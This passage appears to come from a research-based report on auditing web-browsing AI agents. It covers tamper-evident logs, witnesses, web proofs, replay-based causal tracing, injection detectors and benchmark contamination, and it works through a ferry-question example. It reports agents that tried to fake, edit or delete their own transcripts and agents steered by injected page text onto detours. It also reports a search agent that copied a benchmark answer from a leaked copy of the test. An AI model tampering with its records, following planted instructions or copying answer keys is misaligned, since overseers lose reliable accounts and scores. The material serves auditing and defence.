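Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, e(i) is the entry for event i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The table shows the chain for the ferry run, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

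| Entry | Original chain | Recomputed after someone edits e3 | Rebuilt without e2 and e3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, search | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e2, open P3 | a940 | a940 | – |
| e3, open P4 | 15db | c05a | – |
| e4, request P1 | e27f | 48d2 | 62b3 |
| e5, answer | 3b86 | 9e07 | d918 |

Suppose the operator edits e3 so that it names the newspaper instead of the anonymous notice, but doesn't change the stored hashes. The auditor recomputes the chain and gets c05a where the file has 15db. Every later hash differs too, because each depends on the one before.

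Suppose the operator deletes e2 and e3 and computes new hashes for e4 and e5. The function H isn't secret, so the operator can do this in a fraction of a second, and the new chain passes the check. The operator could have covered up the edit to e3 in the same way. The shortened log has no record of a visit to the travel blog or to P4, although the answer still cites P4. An auditor would probably conclude that the model had made up the address.

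*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which covers agents that look for security holes, also describes a hash chain alone as protection against local edits only. It requires operators to store the chain's hashes outside the program that writes the log.

A secret key can stop outsiders from rebuilding a log's hash chain. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), each hash depends on such a key. A simulated attacker changed, deleted, reordered or forged entries in 500 trials, and the check detected every altered log. The attacker didn't have the key, but an operator normally does, so the trials don't show whether the check would catch operators who rewrite their own logs.

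### What a witness can expose

The remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that keeps evidence of the log's earlier state. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package, explains that the witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash.

After the ferry run, the witness would store the number of entries, 5, and the last hash, 3b86. The shortened log has three entries and ends in d918, so neither value matches. The operator could add two invented entries to restore the count, but the last hash would still differ, because finding other entries that produce the same hash is practically impossible with a real hash function. The witness does not need to see which pages the agent visited.

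The witness has to receive its numbers before the operator rewrites anything. If it collects them once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to delete an entry unnoticed.

It also can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the harness skips e4, the chain has four entries from the start, so the witness stores a count of 4 and the chain's hash, and the log always matches them.

### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

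An operator can also sign the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature ties the log to the key's holder, so the operator can't easily disown it later. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) warns in *NovaFabric* that the key's holder can sign a false record, and that no later check will reveal that it is false.

To create a trusted timestamp, an outside authority signs the hash together with the current time. As Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, this shows that the data existed by that time. If an authority stamped the hash 3b86 at 10:05 on 14 January, the operator couldn't pass off a log rewritten in February as one from the day of the run. The stamp doesn't show whether or when the agent opened P4.

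An operator could also have two versions of the log timestamped and later produce the more flattering one. To prevent this, the operator can be required to publish each hash in a transparency log, a public list that can be added to but not changed. An auditor could then see that two versions exist.

Publishing a hash for every run would soon make a very long list. A Merkle tree lets the operator publish one hash for many logs. For four logs with hashes a, b, c and d, that hash is the root:

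root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third log was among them, the operator gives the auditor that log, the hash d and the combined hash H(a, b). The auditor hashes the log to get c, combines c with the other two hashes and compares the result with the published root. The other three logs stay private. For 10,000 runs, the proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

### Why an omission leaves no trace

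All of these methods protect entries already in the log, but Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that they can't show that the log is complete. The proof rests on three premises and covers claims about everything an agent did, such as "the agent opened no page on the operator's block list".

1. The agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may sign them. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that didn't happen.
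2. Independent parties record accurately whatever passes through their systems, and the audited team can't change those records.
3. The auditor judges the claim by a fixed rule that reads only the records. A sound rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. In all other cases it returns "undecidable".

The ferry agent may have done exactly what e1 to e5 describe, in which case the claim about the block list is true. Or it may also have opened a blocked page between e3 and e4 without the harness recording it. In both cases, the operator submits the same five entries with the same hashes and the same signature, and the witness holds the same two numbers.

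The records are identical in both worlds, so the auditor's rule must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with the blocked page and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Zhao concludes that if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record, no signature, chain or outside checkpoint of the submitted entries can support the claim.

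The claim that an agent never visited a blocked page is easier to disprove than to support. One genuine visit is enough to disprove it, but to support it an auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any such visit.

The premise that the team never invents an action is generous, since a harness can easily log a page request it never made. Dropping the premise only adds more ways the claim could be false while the records look the same.

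A better objection is that the proof concerns certainty, which auditors rarely have. Zhao's verdicts leave out the sampling and judgements of importance that a professional auditor would use. Auditors may reasonably trust a log if the operator has nothing to hide and its harness has recorded every event in repeated tests. But this trust rests on evidence about the operator and the harness, which the chain doesn't supply.

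### The experiment with 28 false records

*Hearsay*, by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), tests whether someone who wasn't present at an agent's run can check the record of it. In an experiment from the paper that Zhao cites, a chained log kept by the harness exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records kept by Aider, a harness for agents that write software. They then made Aider write false records as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain verified every time. The researchers also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between Aider and the model, and comparing it with Aider's records revealed every missing reply and every invented sentence.

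The chain was bound to fail this test because the harness computed each hash after determining what to write. The result illustrates Zhao's argument but adds little evidence for it. The test was also easy for the ledger, since the researchers knew in advance what was false.

In their harder, more informative tests, they fixed the comparison rules in advance, ran three harnesses on a model from another company, and altered 66 of the resulting records. Comparing the altered records with the ledger exposed 64 of the changes. The search for invented or rewritten material raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

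An earlier test on records in five formats detected 109 of 115 changes, but its false alarms are harder to judge. With the exceptions named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Adding exceptions reduced that to one, but the researchers wrote some of them after reading the records.

Reading a record carefully is a poor way to detect alterations compared with checking it against a second record. Given only the harness's record and the code before and after the run, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

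The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had created on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or a similar kind left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records in the test with the other company's model. A browsing harness that works the same way could leave a page request out of its log without anyone intending to hide it.

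### Recorders outside the harness

Dai and colleagues put recorders at two points that a harness can't avoid. One records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other records the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. In the test with the other company's model, they also blocked every network route except the one through the recorder.

Both recorders are necessary because a harness can give false information to the model as well as the auditor. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failed software test to "passed" before the model saw it, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's own record. The other recorder had stored the test program's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test failed.

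In the ferry run, a dishonest harness could fetch P4, change "suspended until further notice" to "suspended until March", and pass the altered text to the model. A recorder between the harness and the model would store only the altered text. To expose the change, the operator would need a second recorder between the harness and the web. Most web traffic is encrypted, so unless this recorder decrypted it, it would normally record the website's name but not the page. Dai and colleagues did not test this arrangement because they worked with software tasks.

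The operator still controls the recorder even when it runs outside the harness. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched exactly. The copies were an independent check because the provider was not the operator. When a company runs its own model, harness and search tool, as it does in a consumer chatbot, its copies are not independent.

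Agents may also tamper with their own records. Brömme cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal security evaluation. The investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts, and had successfully faked tool calls in a few demonstrations.

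A log is easier to believe if the agent can't write to it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose application logs the agent's actions and gives the agent no tool for changing the log. The researcher still controls the machine that stores the file, so an external auditor has to trust the researcher not to alter it.

The table covers three recent recorders that divide these tasks differently: halo-record, NovaFabric and a system from *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026).

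| | Agent Flight Recorder | NovaFabric | halo-record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes | Software that intercepts the agent's tool calls | Recording code around the agent, or a relay for its traffic | A package inside the agent |
| Who can verify | Anyone with the disclosed record, its proof and the published hash | Designed for anyone with the exported evidence and a trusted public key | Anyone with the file, though exposing a rebuilt chain takes a witness |
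| Tampering tests | Edits, deletions, reordering and a second version of the log | Three kinds of tampering, all exposed | Help Net Security reports none |
| Completeness | Not a goal | 65% of expected evidence | Not guaranteed |

By default, all three depend on the operator to install the software and send every action through it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Agent Flight Recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event, which has no successor to reveal them. Adding Merkle trees exposed those changes too. Neither method exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log, which an operator produces by deleting entries and recomputing the chain. Comparing that version with hashes published earlier exposed it every time.

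Agent Flight Recorder publishes its hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers so that no single party can rewrite it. If one event is logged per second and one hash is published per 100 events, an attacker has at most about 100 seconds to rewrite a recent entry. Recording 100,000 events this way would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

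Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this mainly for parties who haven't agreed on a witness in advance. They say a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when an operator and an auditor have already agreed on a witness.

NovaFabric is one of the few projects that report how complete their logs are. In tests, it recorded every expected model call and every expected call to connected tools. But across ten scenarios it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence they called for, because it doesn't yet record some types of event. Like AgentTrace, it lets the agent keep running when recording fails, so it drops events if its local storage fills up. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that no independent party has yet tried to verify NovaFabric's exported evidence.

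Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator could make omissions harder by running the tool gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway was the published version, with its recording switched on. The researchers leave this for future work and note that a stolen key or a route around the protected area could still defeat this safeguard.

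### Proving that a page came from its server

A complete and unaltered log can still contain text that no website sent. Ordinary web encryption, called TLS, assures the harness that it is talking to P4's server, but it doesn't prove to an auditor what the server sent. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains that the server doesn't have to sign the data it sends. Both ends of the connection share the keys that protect the data, so the harness could invent a reply and protect it with the same keys.

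A web proof solves this by bringing in a third party, the notary, during the connection. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *VET Your Agent*. For P4 it would work like this:

1. The harness opens a connection to P4's server together with the notary. Each holds part of the session's secret, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. The harness requests the notice. The server sees an ordinary visitor and needs no special software. The harness can read the reply, but the notary can't.
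3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The harness gives the auditor the parts that matter, such as the address and the text of the notice. It can hide cookies and passwords.
5. The auditor checks those parts against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

If the checks succeed, the auditor knows that the server for P4's domain sent that text to the harness. This holds even if the site shows agents a different notice from the one people see. The proof doesn't show who wrote the notice or whether the ferry is suspended.

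Grigor and colleagues measured the delay on calls to AI models, not on web pages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a short first message took 2.46 seconds with a web proof and 1.80 without. By the 32nd message the time had risen to 6.61 seconds, because each message contained the whole conversation so far. Page requests don't build up text like this, so the first message is probably the better guide to opening a small page.

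Large pages are a bigger problem. The public notary in the tests allowed 16 KB of incoming data per session, and the researchers' own notary allowed 64 KB. The roughly 10 KB of text on an average page would fit either limit, but the server sends the page's full code, which is often much larger. A page that totals 2 MB with images and scripts would be about 31 times the higher limit.

For public pages, a relay in a trusted execution environment may be the better choice. The relay fetches the page and signs a statement of what it received. In these tests it added at most about 20% to the time of a call, compared with 15% to 80% for the first message with a web proof. Everything passes through the relay unencrypted, which matters for passwords but hardly for a public ferry notice. Grigor and colleagues also chose a relay of this kind for public market data in a demonstration trading agent.

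A web proof also requires trust in the notary. If the notary helps the operator or loses its signing key, the operator can get a proof of an exchange that never happened. Operators can reduce this risk by using an independent organisation as the notary, splitting the role among several organisations, or running the notary in a trusted execution environment. In the tests, the trusted execution environment made a 32-message session about 12% longer.

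The system also does not guarantee that a proof is recent. An operator could reuse a genuine proof of last winter's notice unless the proof included a trusted timestamp. The operator also chooses which proofs to hand over, so it can leave out a page that contradicts the answer.

### The website's own record

Websites usually keep visitor logs that record the time, the requested page and the visitor's network address. P4's visitor log could confirm e3. The ferry company's log could show whether e4 ever arrived. The agent's log can't show this, because it records a timeout both when a request is lost on the way and when the server is too slow to reply.

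Any program can claim to be a particular company's agent when it requests a page. Signed requests provide better evidence of who sent them. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for applying it to bots and agents. The operator publishes a public key, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. Each signature has a start time and an expiry time, so others can't reuse it indefinitely.

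If P4's server saved the signed request for e3, an auditor could check it without trusting the site's anonymous owner, because the owner can't forge the operator's signature. The operator could disown the request only by claiming somebody had stolen its key.

How much the signature proves depends on which parts of the request it covers. Drafts of Web Bot Auth have allowed agents to sign only the website's domain name. Such a signature would show that the agent contacted the site, but not that it asked for P4. Even a signature over the full address doesn't cover the page that came back.

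A website could also sign its reply, which would prove the page's origin without a notary. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's related proposal, Notarized Agents, services sign receipts for the calls they receive and publish the encrypted receipts to a transparency log with witnesses. Both methods require websites to change their software, but web proofs do not.

Because the operator doesn't write websites' logs, an auditor can use them to check whether the agent's log is complete. Suppose the operator claims that its agent never visited a certain blocked site. If the site's log contains a request signed with the operator's key, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the claim is more plausible, but the agent could have sent an unsigned request or read a stored copy. An auditor also can't ask every website, and sites may refuse to share their logs.

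### Reliance on the page

For P4, an auditor might have a log that matches the witness's numbers, a web proof of the notice, a signed request in the server's log, and an outside recorder's copy of the text that reached the model. This evidence doesn't show that the model relied on the notice, because it would exist whether the model took its answer from P4 (run A) or answered from memory (run B). Only a replay could distinguish the two runs.

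## Finding where an agent was steered off course

Suppose the Northport ferry is running, so the answer "suspended until March" is wrong. Event e3 in the log is odd because the agent went from the travel blog (P3) to an anonymous notice (P4) that no search had returned. Someone may have steered the agent there, or it may have made the mistake on its own.

### Four causes of one path

At least four causes could have produced the events e1 to e5.

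| Cause | What happened in the ferry run | What reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instructions | P3 contains text telling AI agents to consult P4 before answering | The captured text of P3, in the form the model received |
| Planted link or redirect | Someone made the short link in P3, labelled "latest service notice", lead to P4 instead of the harbour office's page | Referring page, link text, requested address and final address |
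| Misleading page | The blogger linked to P4 in good faith, but P4 falsely says the ferry is suspended | The captured text of P4, compared with an independent source |
| The agent's own error | P4 correctly says that one early sailing is suspended until March, and the agent applied this to the whole service | The captured text of P4, the portion passed to the model, and the answer |

Instructions injected into web pages (indirect prompt injection) work because the model receives the question and the pages as one body of text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) explain in *DriftNet* that a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

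A log that lists only searches and addresses is the same in all four cases, so an auditor with only that log can't tell an attack from careless reading. The auditor also needs to know which part of the page the harness passed to the model, because if the harness cut off the words that limit the suspension to one sailing, the model didn't misread anything.

A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. An injected instruction or a planted link explains how the agent reached P4, and a false statement or a misreading explains why it then answered wrongly. Someone who plants a link to P4 has probably also written a false notice for agents to find.

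### Detours that end in a normal answer

In an early demonstration of steering through page content, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues tested four agents that operate a browser, including OpenAI's Operator (*Mind the Web*, June 2025). The attacker could only add content, such as comments or advertisements, to pages the agent might visit. The added content appeared to help with the user's task, and in one example it sent the agent to an outside website for a supposedly fuller analysis. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time across nine kinds of harm, from leaked passwords to an activated camera.

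Those agents are now more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect on the path still matters, because a visit to an outside site looks like ordinary research in a log if it seems to serve the task. A comment under the travel blog could have sent the ferry agent to P4 in the same way.

*LoginTrap*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests a detour to a login page controlled by the attacker. The study added a pop-up linking to that page to copies of real web pages. The tasks didn't require logging in, but agents clicked the link before starting the task and then entered private details. This happened in 86% of cases on average across the underlying models, and in 79% across different agent designs. The attack combines a planted link with text that makes the login seem necessary, so it doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. In the log, an auditor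 would see a visit to a login page that the agent didn't need to answer the question.

An agent can also take a detour and then finish its original task. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built simulated websites where an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had to move from page to page to find the information for an answer. They placed steering text on up to three pages, which led the agent into a restricted area to do something harmful and then back to its task.

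| Outcome | Long tasks | Medium tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's | 47.6% | 23.8% |
| Attacker's goal only | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| User's goal only | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Neither | 9.5% | 24.6% |

In five out of six successful attacks on long tasks, the agent also completed the user's task. Someone who investigated only failed tasks would have missed most of them. The researchers had simplified the harmful operations so that the agent wouldn't fail through lack of skill, so the attacker's success rate is probably higher than it would be on real websites.

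The detour makes the run longer. Hijacked runs averaged 16.64 steps, compared with 9.92 for unaffected runs, and the first hijacked step came on average between the fifth and sixth steps. But an auditor rarely knows how long a run should have been, and broken links or a slow website would also add steps.

### Wrong answers without a detour

A misleading page can cause a wrong answer without leaving anything unusual in the log. The agent finds the page in its search results, opens it for a good reason and relies on its content.

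Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often misleading documents led research agents to endorse false conclusions. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and wrote documents that supported it but contained no instructions to the agent. They added these documents to the material available to two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The model that judged the reports agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

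None of the reports reached the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with one document and 61.0% did with three. Google's Gemini Deep Research reached it in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, although the researchers had to supply the documents as local files while it searched the live web.

The timing of the documents mattered most. The open systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they received them just before writing the report. In the ferry run, the agent made only one failed request between P4 and its answer, so it had almost no chance to find anything that contradicted the notice.

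These rates probably overstate the risk from a page like P4. Most of the tests used documents styled as papers from respected institutions, while P4 is an unsigned notice. Documents styled as social media posts misled the open systems in 37.5% of reports, and those from low-authority sources misled Gemini in only 8%.

The rate was higher in a simpler condition in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), where models received ten search results and were asked to respond immediately. They accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten documents was fabricated, and at least 98.0% when five or more were. That is close to the rate for documents that reached the research agents just before writing, perhaps because neither group could search further.

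All three models that ran the open frameworks had correctly classified Zhu and colleagues' documents as misleading when asked to check them, but they still adopted the false conclusions while doing research. An auditor therefore can't rule out P4 as the source of an error just because the same model rejects it when shown it afterwards.

An agent can go wrong even when the page it reads is accurate. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent had received. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. In the ferry example, such a document could be a genuine notice from the previous winter. A careful reader would notice the date, so the mistake is better described as the agent's own error than as the result of a misleading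 page.

The error may also start before the agent opens anything. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes an experiment that collects a model's wrong answers from five attempts without web access, then compares searches with and without the wrong answer as a hint. An auditor can use the first step and ask the ferry question several times without web access. If the model often replies "suspended until March", it may have had the wrong answer before e1.

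### Tracing the ferry run

The auditor first looks for the earliest event that doesn't follow from the task. A practical test is whether someone with only the question and the search results would have expected the request. The search at e1 passes this test. Opening the blog at e2 also passes, because P3 was in the results, although the operator's timetable would have been a better choice. The request at e3 fails, because P4's address was in neither the question nor the results. If the harness left events out of the log, an earlier unexpected event may be missing.

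Next, the auditor reads what entered the model's context just before e3, which was the search extracts followed by the text of P3. The auditor should use the copy captured during the run, because the site may show people a different page. The auditor should also read it in the format the model received, because converting a page to another format can remove or alter an injection, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++*. In 24.4% of the attacked pages they collected, the injection and the page had no language in common, so the auditor shouldn't skip a stray passage in a foreign language.

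The auditor may have to read further back than P3. In WebTrap, the earliest steering text only pointed the agent in a direction, and the harmful goal appeared on a later page, so a link choice that looks reasonable may already be part of the detour.

Suppose the auditor finds a sentence in P3 telling AI agents to consult P4. The agent read P3 before P4, and P4 before giving the wrong answer, but this order doesn't prove that the sentence caused the visit to P4 or the wrong answer. The timeout at e4 also came after the agent read P4, and the notice is very unlikely to have caused it. The agent may have ignored the sentence and followed the link because of its label, or the model may have answered from memory, as in run B.

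A replay can separate these possibilities. The auditor restarts the agent from the end of e1, using the stored pages, and repeats this 40 times. In 20 replays the harness provides P3 as captured. In the other 20 it deletes P3 from the search results and refuses any request for it. The wrong answer appears in 17 of the 20 replays with P3 and in 2 of the 20 without:

effect of P3 = 17/20 − 2/20 = 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75

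P3 therefore raises the rate of wrong answers by 75 percentage points. Researchers who study failed runs use the same logic. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reviews several methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event, rerun the agent from that point and compare the outcomes. In *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, the software replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. If the outcome changes, it treats the replaced step as responsible.

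*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a variant that reruns one of the agent's choices with the same model and settings and measures how the outcomes shift. An auditor could rerun e3 this way without changing P3. If the agent follows the link to P4 nearly every time, something in its context is strongly influencing that choice. If it follows the link once in 20 attempts, the original choice was mostly chance.

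### What the 75 points support

If P3 made no difference, a split as uneven as 17 and 2 would occur about three times in a million. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 87 percentage points from 20 replays on each side.

The result is evidence that P3 makes this wrong answer much more likely for this model, harness and set of stored pages. It doesn't prove that P3 caused the answer in the original run, because the agent also got it wrong twice without P3. If the agent fails for other reasons at the same rate when P3 is present, P3 probably accounts for about 15 of the 17 wrong answers.

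The result also doesn't show which of the four causes led to the wrong answers. P3 was the agent's only route to P4, so removing the blog also removes the notice. The number of wrong answers would fall even if the blogger and the author of P4 were both honest and the agent had misread the notice. To separate the causes, the auditor has to replay the run with smaller changes.

| Change before the replay | What a large fall in wrong answers supports |
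| --- | --- |
| Delete the instruction from P3 but keep the link | The agent obeyed an injected instruction |
| Keep P3's text but make its link lead to the harbour office's page | The link's destination mattered |
| Keep P3 and its link but correct the false sentence in P4 | The agent relied on P4's false statement |

More than one change can make the wrong answer less frequent. For example, if an instruction sends the agent to a false notice, either removing the instruction or correcting the notice can have this effect. If the agent still gives the wrong answer when P4 is accurate and P3 contains no instruction, the error is probably the agent's own.

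The comparison is only fair if the auditor changes nothing on the page except the injection. BrowseSafe++ is a good model for this. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the two pages in each pair differ only in whether an injection is present. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a real website that a deployed browser agent had read.

Deleting a page also shortens the text the model reads, which could affect the answer. The auditor can check this by replacing P3 with unrelated text of the same length. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), control passages of filler or irrelevant text changed a single agent's accuracy by at most 0.06, apart from one case of 0.19, while relevant false passages lowered it by 0.12 to 0.43. The length of P3 is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of 0.75.

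Replays can't reveal anyone's intentions. If the short link's destination mattered, the blogger may have planted the link, or someone else may have taken it over later. An archived copy of P3 or the link service's records might show which happened.

### Replays that differ from the original run

Agents vary between runs, so a single replay proves little. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed agents without guidance repaired 6.90% of the failures. ReplayRCA therefore measures a repair as the difference between the success rates of two sets of continuations.

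A single pair of replays can mislead. If the true rates of wrong answers in the ferry example are 85% with P3 and 10% without it, one pair gives the expected result, wrong with P3 and right without it, only about 77% of the time (0.85 × 0.90). The auditor should also decide what counts as a wrong answer before seeing the results. Otherwise, an answer like "Reduced service until March" could be counted as right in one group and wrong in the other.

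Live pages are a harder problem, because they may have changed by the time of the replay. The replay can use stored copies of the pages that the agent opened in January, but an agent without P3 may open other pages. For instance, it might open the newspaper article, which the harness never saved because the original agent never requested it.

Operators can reduce this problem by capturing every page in the search results during the run, including those the agent doesn't open. If a replay still reaches an uncaptured page, the auditor can stop the replay and count it separately. If 15 of the 20 replays without P3 end this way, the remaining five are too few, and perhaps too unusual, to compare with the replays that include P3.

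To measure P3's effect in the original run, the harness should also repeat the timeout on P1 in both groups. The auditor can then run a second comparison in which the timetable loads. If the agent reads the timetable and answers correctly despite P3, the timeout was also a cause of the wrong answer. Causal Agent Replay handles cases like this, where no single step is responsible on its own, by dividing the effect among several steps.

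Replaying a run requires control of the harness and access to the same version of the model. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, an external auditor usually needs the provider to conduct the replay, and the provider may have already retired the model.

### Causes further back

Some methods avoid replays by estimating from the record which earlier step caused a given action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for these methods, built from 1,351 runs. For each run, language models labelled one earlier item in the record, such as a message or a tool call with its result, as the main cause of a particular action. The labels then went through automated checks and human review.

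The researchers tested two simple methods. Leave-one-out removes one component from the record and calculates how much less likely the model becomes to take the same action:

score(c) = average log-probability with the full record − average log-probability without c

Incremental scoring adds the record's components one at a time and measures how much each one raises the probability of the action. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of cases, compared with 36.9% for incremental scoring. Both did worse when the cause was further from the action.

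| Action to explain | Method | Cause directly before the action | Cause further back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe action | Leave-one-out | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Unsafe action | Incremental | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Refusal of an unsafe request | Leave-one-out | 94.6% | 44.6% |
| Refusal of an unsafe request | Incremental | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| Step in the user's task | Leave-one-out | 100% | 12.0% |
| Step in the user's task | Incremental | 100% | 46.9% |

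The perfect scores mean little, since in those runs the methods had only two components to choose from.

For 342 of the 531 unsafe actions tested (64%), the cause was further back than the component directly before the action, so an auditor who read only that component would usually miss it. Reading back seven components would have been enough to find the cause for about 90% of them.

The drop with distance is also a reason to start the ferry investigation from e3 rather than from the answer, because P3 comes directly before the request for P4 but three events before e5. Leave-one-out might give the blog a score near zero for e5, because it deletes P3 from the record but leaves the text of P4. A replay from e1 would also count the blog's effect on the agent's route.

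The benchmark's labels are a weak standard, because some runs have more than one plausible cause and language models did most of the labelling. Both methods need the model's probabilities, which many outside auditors can't obtain. They take little enough compute to be useful for suggesting where to look, but at these success rates an auditor should confirm the suggestion with a replay.

### False alarms on ordinary browsing

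A service with thousands of runs a day needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's DriftNet is a small model that reads a finished log and labels each step as benign, the point where an injection entered, an action that served the attacker, or an injection that the agent saw and resisted. If P3 contained an instruction that the agent obeyed, the correct labels would be "injection point" for e2 and "hijacked" for e3.

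DriftNet receives the text of each step, including the agent's stated reasoning and the tool's result. It also receives four signals showing whether the action involved an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and organisation. It doesn't need access to the agent's model. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested it on synthetic runs, using different task templates for training and testing.

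The detector found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the 775 attacked runs in the test. It raised no alarm on the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection. It caught 98.6% of the attacks in which the agent obeyed for one or two steps and then returned to its task. A simpler detector, based on suspicious words and counts of outside addresses, caught only 11.1% of those attacks.

The results are less convincing for real browsing. One language model generated all the runs, and each had 3 to 11 steps, so even the longest was shorter than the average hijacked run in WebTrap. A program given only a run's invented user and organisation correctly classified it as attacked or not 86.9% of the time. This flaw in the dataset could have inflated the figures for detecting attacked runs, but it can't explain how DriftNet found the right step within a run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did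 not test DriftNet on real traffic or against attackers who knew about the detector.

False alarms were most common in web tasks, at 3.9% of the runs without a successful attack. Ordinary browsing also takes an agent to addresses outside the user's known sites, so DriftNet flagged some harmless visits as attacks. This is a serious weakness for a research agent, which has to find unfamiliar pages. In the ferry run, for example, every page would count as outside the user's known sites.

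When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a service handles 10,000 runs a day and attackers steer one in 1,000. A detector with DriftNet's web results would catch all 10 attacked runs but also raise about 390 false alarms, so only one alarm in 40 would be real. Raising the threshold would hardly help, because DriftNet assigned a probability above 99% to 12 of its 14 false alarms in the whole test.

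Checking single pages for injections also raises false alarms. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, the highest-scoring general model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of harmless pages, depending on the format. Small detectors that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained on the paired pages wrongly flagged only 1.35% to 7.40%. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but still obeyed it during a task, so a page check doesn't show what the agent did with the page. An auditor can use alarms to decide which runs to replay. They should also replay some runs that raised no alarm, because neither kind of detector looks for a false notice that contains no instructions.

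## Checking benchmark results against the navigation log

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare systems. They often publish the questions and answers so that others can repeat the test, and an agent with web access may find them. The scoring program compares only the final answer with the answer key, so an agent that copied the answer scores the same as one that worked it out.

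Contamination at search time occurs when an agent retrieves a page containing the test answers during a benchmark run. A complete navigation log will list that page. The log has no record of an older kind of contamination, in which a model sees the test answers during training.

### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks. They logged every address the agents retrieved and searched the list for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

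| Benchmark | Attempts with a copy among the retrieved pages |
| --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 expert-written questions | 3.4% for each agent (80 to 86 questions) |
| SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions, each asked four times | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In one run, an agent compared its own answer, which was wrong, with the one in a copy of Humanity's Last Exam and submitted the copy's answer.

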